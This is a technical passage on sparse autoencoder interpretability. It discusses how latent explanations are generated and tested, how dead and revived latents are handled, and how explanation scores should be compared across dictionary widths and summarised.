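*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models on up to 48,000 pairs of decoder directions and explanations. The explanations came from Neuronpedia, and a language model filtered them for quality. The method scaled each direction to match the average length of the activations it was added to, which largely avoided having to choose a separate scale for each latent.

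The largest model's explanations of new latents in a dictionary of 262,000 agreed with Neuronpedia's for 56% of latents sampled from the whole dictionary, and for 81% of those with low index numbers, which the dictionary's training method prioritises. These latents came from a layer about a quarter of the way through the model. In the latest layer tested, agreement on the sample from the whole dictionary was at most 25%.

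Every latent in these tests fires, because the Neuronpedia explanations came from activating examples. The filter also kept only latents whose examples had a clear pattern. The drop from 81% to 56% suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the kind of latent, so neither figure is a good estimate for dead latents.

*SAEExplainer* also trains a model to explain latents from their vectors, but then improves it by checking which of several candidate explanations leads to stronger activations. This check cannot rank explanations of a dead latent if none of the texts activate it, but any text that does gives the researcher an activating example.

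### Why a plausible label needs a control

Even a random direction promotes some tokens more than others. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so if a random direction's scores follow a bell curve, its top 50 tokens all lie more than 3.5 standard deviations above the average. These tokens may also seem related, because words with similar meanings, such as "buy" and "purchase", tend to have similar vectors in the output matrix.

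The explainer may then write a convincing label based on a weak coincidence. In their prompt for vocabulary projection, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tell it to look for a cohesive theme, disregard noise and avoid generic answers. These instructions discourage it from answering that the tokens have nothing in common.

This matters most for latents that have been dead since training began. Their decoder columns may still be close to their random initial directions, unless something like the auxiliary loss has moved them. A label for such a latent would describe its random starting weights, even if the label matched the tokens well.

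*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) characterises latents by the standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of their scores across the vocabulary. Kurtosis, for example, is high when a few tokens have extreme scores. Comparing these statistics with those of random directions takes little compute and identifies dead latents whose decoders probably contain some structure.

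A stricter control would run the whole procedure on 200 dead latents, 200 alive latents and 200 random directions of the same length, with the same KL divergence for all three groups. A judge would try to match each label to text from the corresponding intervention. Some labels for random directions will pass, since they describe real effects of adding those directions. If 45% of the labels for dead latents pass and 43% of the labels for random directions also pass, the labels provide almost no evidence that the dead latents represent anything.

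### Whether revived latents become interpretable

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that output-based methods can often explain revived latents easily. In their main example, vocabulary projection suggested that a dead latent for layer 23 was about gaming, players and game mechanics. The latent fired on a line about "player agency" and branching narratives, and amplifying it made the model write about games. The match between input and output makes this example convincing, but they give no average explanation score for the 576 revived latents.

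Simon and colleagues provide broader evidence from mean-centring, though they compared whole dictionaries rather than following individual latents. On artificial data, the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent rose from 0.38 to 0.97. On ESM3, they counted how many of 187 biological concepts had a latent that predicted them with an F1 above 0.7:

| Width | Without centring | With centring |
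|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred dictionary therefore covered more concepts than an uncentred one four times as wide. In the widest dictionaries, the similarity score for the inputs that most strongly activate a latent was above zero for about 1,400 latents without centring and about 5,000 with it. Almost all 8,192 latents in the centred dictionary fired, so roughly 3,000 of them did so without measurable coherence. Preventing latents from dying thus produced many more coherent ones, but a latent that fires is not necessarily interpretable.

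They ran these quality tests only on artificial data and on protein and vision models. The missing experiment for language models is to score revived latents on natural text. A researcher could search a large corpus for the tokens that revived each latent, keep the latents that fire in at least 20 separate documents, and score their explanations against hard negatives. The 423 latents that fired after a single token would be a good place to start, because searching for one token takes little compute. The researcher should also report how many latents never fire on natural text, since the scores would cover only those that do.

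## Comparing explanation scores across dictionary widths

Explanation scores rise slightly as dictionaries widen, at least up to about 131,000 latents, but it is unclear whether they keep rising into the millions. Few researchers have scored dictionaries that wide, and the usual average covers only latents that fire often enough to test. A wide dictionary can therefore have a higher average than a narrow one even if most of its latents have no explanation.

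### Comparisons within one language model

Paulo and colleagues scored dictionaries of 16,000 and 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, using the same explainer and judge. They also scored dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and the ordinary neurons of both models. They counted a neuron as firing only if it was among the 32 or 256 most active on a token. The table gives median scores, with interquartile ranges in brackets.

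| What was scored | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 0.83 (0.68–0.85) |
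| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents, MLP output | 0.79 (0.69–0.86) | 0.79 (0.64–0.85) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 (0.50–0.59) |

On Gemma, an eightfold increase in width raised the median score by 0.03 on fuzzing and 0.04 on detection. If each median comes from about 500 latents, the size of the main test set, the standard error of these differences is about 0.012, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the effect is small, similar to the 0.04 difference in median detection score between the residual stream and the MLP output on Llama.

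The Llama scores cannot show whether the Gemma trend continues to 262,000 latents, because the language model and the autoencoders' training both differ. Paulo and colleagues trained the Llama dictionaries on RedPajama, which they also drew the examples from, while Google trained the Gemma dictionaries on other text. The width of the Llama dictionaries is also uncertain, since the paper gives 262,000 latents alongside the scores but 65,000 in its description of the dictionaries. The widest Gemma dictionary and the Llama residual-stream dictionary have the same upper quartiles, 0.86 for fuzzing and 0.85 for detection, so the Llama dictionary's advantage is in its middling latents.

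In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared more widths and more types of autoencoder. They trained dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using the same 500 million tokens in the same order. GPT-4o mini explained and judged 1,000 latents from each dictionary. Averaged over dictionaries with an L0 between 40 and 200, explanation scores generally rose with width for every type, even though the widest dictionaries had only a sixteenth as much training text per latent as the narrowest.

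But other measures got worse as width increased. Feature absorption, in which a broad latent fails to activate on cases that more specific latents cover, increased for all types of autoencoder. When Karvonen and colleagues deleted a fixed number of latents to remove an unwanted concept, such as gender, from a classifier, most types did worse at larger widths. The main exception was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and specific latents together. Its absorption increased only slightly, and it generally got better at removing concepts.

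Explanation scores can easily miss absorption. Suppose a latent fires on all words that start with S except an arbitrary 5%. The explanation "words that start with S" fits every activating text in the test. The exceptions can lower the score only if they appear among the non-activating texts, and a random sample contains few texts whose only S-words are exceptions. A wider dictionary can therefore have higher explanation scores even if more of its latents have such gaps.

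Gao and colleagues compared autoencoders on GPT-2 small with different widths and numbers of active latents, using N2G's token patterns as explanations. The patterns generally fitted best in dictionaries with more total latents and fewer active ones. One exception was a dictionary with 2,048 latents, 512 of them active on each token. Its average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens, and many fire far more often, so even a crude pattern matches them well. At the same width and a similar L0, N2G's recall was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK autoencoders as for ReLU ones, while its precision was only slightly lower. A comparison across widths should therefore use one type of autoencoder.

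Llama Scope rated latents only from its narrower dictionaries, which have 32,000 latents, so it does not show whether wider dictionaries are easier to explain. For each of 768 latents, GPT-4o read the 20 examples that activated it most strongly and rated how clear their common pattern was, from 1 to 5. It did not test the explanations on new text. In a manual check of some of these latents, about 10% had no recognisable pattern. The wider dictionaries, which have 128,000 latents, contained some more specific latents. One fired only on Brexit, while the closest latent in the narrower dictionaries covered historical movements in general.

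### What changes along with width

The effect of width is hard to isolate because, at a similar L0, latents in a wider dictionary fire less often. In the residual-stream dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues used, L0 averaged about 39 across layers at the smaller width and 43 at the larger one. The average latent therefore fired on one token in 420 in the narrow dictionary and one in 3,000 in the wide one. Matching the narrow dictionary's firing rate would have required an L0 of about 310 in the wide one. That higher L0 could itself have lowered the scores, since Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often makes latents easier to interpret.

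The same Gemma neurons scored 0.62 on fuzzing when only the top 32 counted as firing and 0.59 when the top 256 did, which suggests that sparsity alone can raise a score. Part of the rise in scores from 16,000 to 131,000 latents could have a similar cause.

More specific latents also make the random non-activating texts easier to reject. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of the activating texts at both widths, but rejects 80% of the random texts for the narrow dictionary and 88% for the wide one. Balanced accuracy then rises from 0.70 to 0.74, even though the judge is no better at recognising activating texts. This increase is as large as the whole difference in detection scores on Gemma.

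Finally, researchers have to drop more latents from a wide dictionary because more of its latents have too few examples. The table shows how often an average latent fires if L0 is 100. Karvonen and colleagues take their examples from 2 million tokens, and Paulo and colleagues from 10 million.

| Width | Average firings in 2 million tokens | Average firings in 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 49,000 | 244,000 |
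| 65,536 | 3,100 | 15,000 |
| 1 million | 190 | 950 |
| 16 million | 12 | 60 |
| 34 million | 6 | 30 |

Most latents fire less often than the average. A rule that requires 140 examples per latent may therefore exclude few latents at a width of 65,536 but most of them at 16 million. The scores at the two widths would then cover very different shares of the dictionary.

Leaving out rare latents could even reverse the result on Gemma. On RedPajama, about 30% of the latents in the wide dictionary fired at most 200 times, against about 10% in the narrow one. The standard test that Paulo and colleagues used needs at least 100 activating texts, so it must leave out many rare latents. If it leaves out all latents with at most 200 firings, and these would all have scored below the median, the median detection score for the whole dictionary would be about 0.65 for the wide dictionary and 0.68 for the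 narrow one. If they would all have scored above the median, the medians would be about 0.83 and 0.72. The published medians are therefore weak evidence about the whole dictionary, though they are good evidence about latents that fire often enough to test.

### The widest dictionary with published scores

The widest sparse autoencoders with published explanation scores for a broad sample of latents seem to have about 1 million latents. Tian and colleagues scored latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary of that width, but their filters left only about a fifth of the sample. Karvonen and colleagues ran their benchmark on Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to 1 million latents, although their main analysis of width stops at 65,000.

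Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation for each and used it to predict activations on new text. The latents scored significantly higher on average. The researchers did not say which dictionary these latents came from, but it was probably the one with 1 million latents, which they used in a related comparison with neurons. In that comparison, 82% of latents had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3, so most latents were not just copies of neurons.

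"Scaling Monosemanticity" gives no comparable score for its dictionaries of 4 million and 34 million latents. It does test two latents from the wider dictionary, one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for brain sciences. Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 activating examples of each latent fitted its explanation, on a scale from 0 to 3, and the strong activations all fitted well. But Templeton and colleagues had chosen these latents because they were easy to interpret. An appendix describes dozens of latents from the same dictionary that may be relevant to safety, but does not score the descriptions.

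OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million latents has no explanation score either, since Gao and colleagues measured the fit of N2G only on GPT-2 small. They write that many random activations, especially on GPT-4, did not yet fit a single clear meaning, so the trend on small models may not continue on larger ones.

Explanation scores for Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing dictionaries, which have up to tens of millions of latents, would not extend a trend for sparse autoencoders. These dictionaries are cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of a model's MLP layers instead of reconstructing the activations they read.

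*Gemma Scope 2* could support a better comparison because McDougall and colleagues trained its 1-million-latent dictionaries at three levels of sparsity. A researcher could measure how sparsity affects explanation scores at that width, then compare those dictionaries with narrower ones at the same L0.

### Including dead latents in the average

An invented example shows how much the treatment of dead latents matters. A narrow dictionary has 1 million latents, 2% of them dead, and its alive latents score 0.75 on average. A wide dictionary has 34 million latents, 65% of them dead, and its alive latents score 0.80 on average. We assume for now that every alive latent has enough examples to be scored.

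A dead latent has no explanation that a judge could use, so one option is to count it at the chance level of 0.50. If *d* is the dead share and *S* the average score of alive latents, the average for the whole dictionary is

$$S_{\text{all}} = (1-d)\,S + 0.5\,d$$

This gives about 0.75 for the narrow dictionary and 0.61 for the wide one, so the ranking reverses. The wide dictionary would rank higher only if fewer than about 18% of its latents were dead. If 7% were dead, the rate Gao and colleagues achieved with 16 million latents, its average would be 0.78.

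The wide dictionary still contains far more well-explained latents, meaning those that score at least 0.80. This assumes that the scores of alive latents follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.16, about the spread in the tests on Gemma.

| | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Total latents | 1.05 million | 33.6 million |
| Alive latents | 1.03 million | 11.7 million |
| Average score of alive latents | 0.75 | 0.80 |
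| Average score with dead latents at 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Alive latents scoring at least 0.80 | 38% | 50% |
| Number scoring at least 0.80 | 0.39 million | 5.9 million |

The wide dictionary has about 15 times as many well-explained latents, so it is probably better for finding latents about a particular subject. Dead latents only take up memory in that kind of search, but the 22 million that never fired matter when judging whether the extra width was worth the training compute.

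In practice, many of the 11.7 million alive latents would have too few examples to be scored. Suppose 40% are unscored and the average of 0.80 covers only the rest. The average for all alive latents could then be anywhere from 0.68, if the unscored latents would score at chance, to 0.88, if they would all score perfectly. The number of latents known to score at least 0.80 would fall to about 3.5 million, still nine times as many as in the narrow dictionary.

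These counts do not measure how many concepts each dictionary covers. Feature splitting can turn one well-explained latent into eleven, which adds ten to the count but perhaps no new subject. To measure coverage, a researcher could start from a list of concepts and check which have a latent, as Templeton and colleagues did for cities and chemical elements.

Giving dead latents a score of 0.50 makes sense only when 0.50 is the chance level. For simulation scores, the equivalent value would be 0. The result also depends on the sample used to identify dead latents.

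### Weighting by latent or by firing

Most published averages give every scored latent the same weight, however often it fires. The alternative is to weight each latent by its firing frequency. If latent *i* has a score *sᵢ* and a firing frequency *fᵢ*, the two averages over *n* scored latents are

$$S_{\text{latent}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i, \qquad S_{\text{firing}} = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,s_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

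If every alive latent has a score, the frequencies sum to L0. Dead latents have a frequency of zero, so they don't affect the firing-weighted average.

The average score per latent and the average per firing can differ a lot. Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 alive latents and an L0 of 100. On a typical token, 60 of the 100 active latents come from a group of 1,000 common latents, whose explanations score 0.60 on average. The other 40 come from the remaining 99,000 latents, whose explanations average 0.80. The average score is then 0.80 per latent but 0.68 per firing. A researcher who looks up every latent active in a sentence will mostly find mediocre explanations, even though a random sample of latents would mostly have good ones.

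Weighting latents by how often they fire also gives rare latents almost no effect on the average score. In a sample of ten million tokens, a latent that fires five times counts a hundred-thousandth as much as one that fires 500,000 times. This is reasonable for explaining typical text, but a researcher looking for latents about a rare and dangerous subject needs separate averages for different ranges of firing frequency.

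Gao and colleagues tested a related measure that uses explanations to rebuild the model's activations. For each latent, they used the N2G patterns to predict its activation on every token. They then passed these predictions through the decoder, put the result into GPT-2 in place of the real activations, and measured how well the model predicted text. This measure gives more weight to explanations of latents that activate often, because they affect more tokens.

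This measure also penalises explanations that are too broad. If *s* is the predicted activation and *a* the true one, Gao and colleagues multiply the prediction by

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s\,a]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

which is the factor that minimises the squared error between *a* and *cs*. If the prediction is simply 1 wherever a pattern matches, *c* equals the pattern's precision times the latent's average activation when it fires on a match. For a rare latent described by a pattern with 1% precision, the predicted activation is therefore only 1% of its usual strength, and the explanation contributes almost nothing. In an ordinary balanced test, the same explanation could score close to 1.

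On GPT-2, wider dictionaries with fewer active latents gave better predictions on this measure too, and the N2G explanations captured more of the model's behaviour than a baseline that explained only pairs of adjacent tokens. The result does not show how natural-language explanations would perform. Testing them in the same way would require a judge to predict every latent's activation on every token, which would take a lot of compute for a dictionary with millions of latents.

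### Choosing a summary

The right summary depends on what the reader wants to know:

| Question | Suitable summary |
|---|---|
| How good is the explanation of a typical latent that fires often enough to test? | Average or median over scored latents, with the share left unscored |
| How much of the dictionary's width yields usable explanations? | Average over all latents, with dead ones at chance and a range for unscored ones |
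| How many latents can a researcher search by their explanations? | Number of latents above a stated score |
| How well do the explanations cover the latents active in ordinary text? | Average weighted by firing frequency |
| How much of the model's behaviour do the explanations capture? | Prediction loss after rebuilding the activations from the explanations |
| Are the rare latents well explained? | Separate averages by firing frequency, with the share unscored in each range |

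Medians and means can also give different impressions. For the Llama residual-stream dictionary, the median detection score was 0.83, and the middle half of the scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.85. Because this range extends much further below the median than above it, the mean is probably well below the median. Publishing the whole distribution avoids this problem and lets readers count the latents above any threshold.

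### A checklist for published averages

Before comparing explanation scores from two dictionaries, a reader should check the following:

1. **Model and position.** Do both dictionaries come from the same layer and position of the same language model?
2. **Width, L0 and type.** If L0 or the type of autoencoder differs, width may not be the cause of the difference.
3. **Training text.** How many tokens did each dictionary train on, and how many is that per latent?
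4. **Choice of latents.** Did the researchers sample latents at random from the whole dictionary, or pick them because they looked interpretable?
5. **Dead latents.** What share never fired, and in what sample of text?
6. **Unscored latents.** How many examples did a latent need, and what share of the alive latents had too few?
7. **The test.** What is the chance level, and were the non-activating texts random or chosen to be hard?
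8. **Explainer and judge.** Did the same models, with the same prompts, explain and judge the latents of both dictionaries?
9. **The average.** Is it a mean or a median, and does it weight latents equally or by how often they fire?
10. **Uncertainty.** How many latents did the researchers score? With 100 latents per dictionary and a standard deviation of 0.16, the difference between two means has a standard error of about 0.02, so a gap of 0.03 could easily be chance.

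The wide Gemma dictionary's median detection score of 0.74 covers only latents with at least 100 activating texts. In ten million tokens of RedPajama, 15% of the dictionary's latents never fired and another 15% fired at most about 200 times, so the score describes at most 85% of the dictionary and possibly only about 70%.
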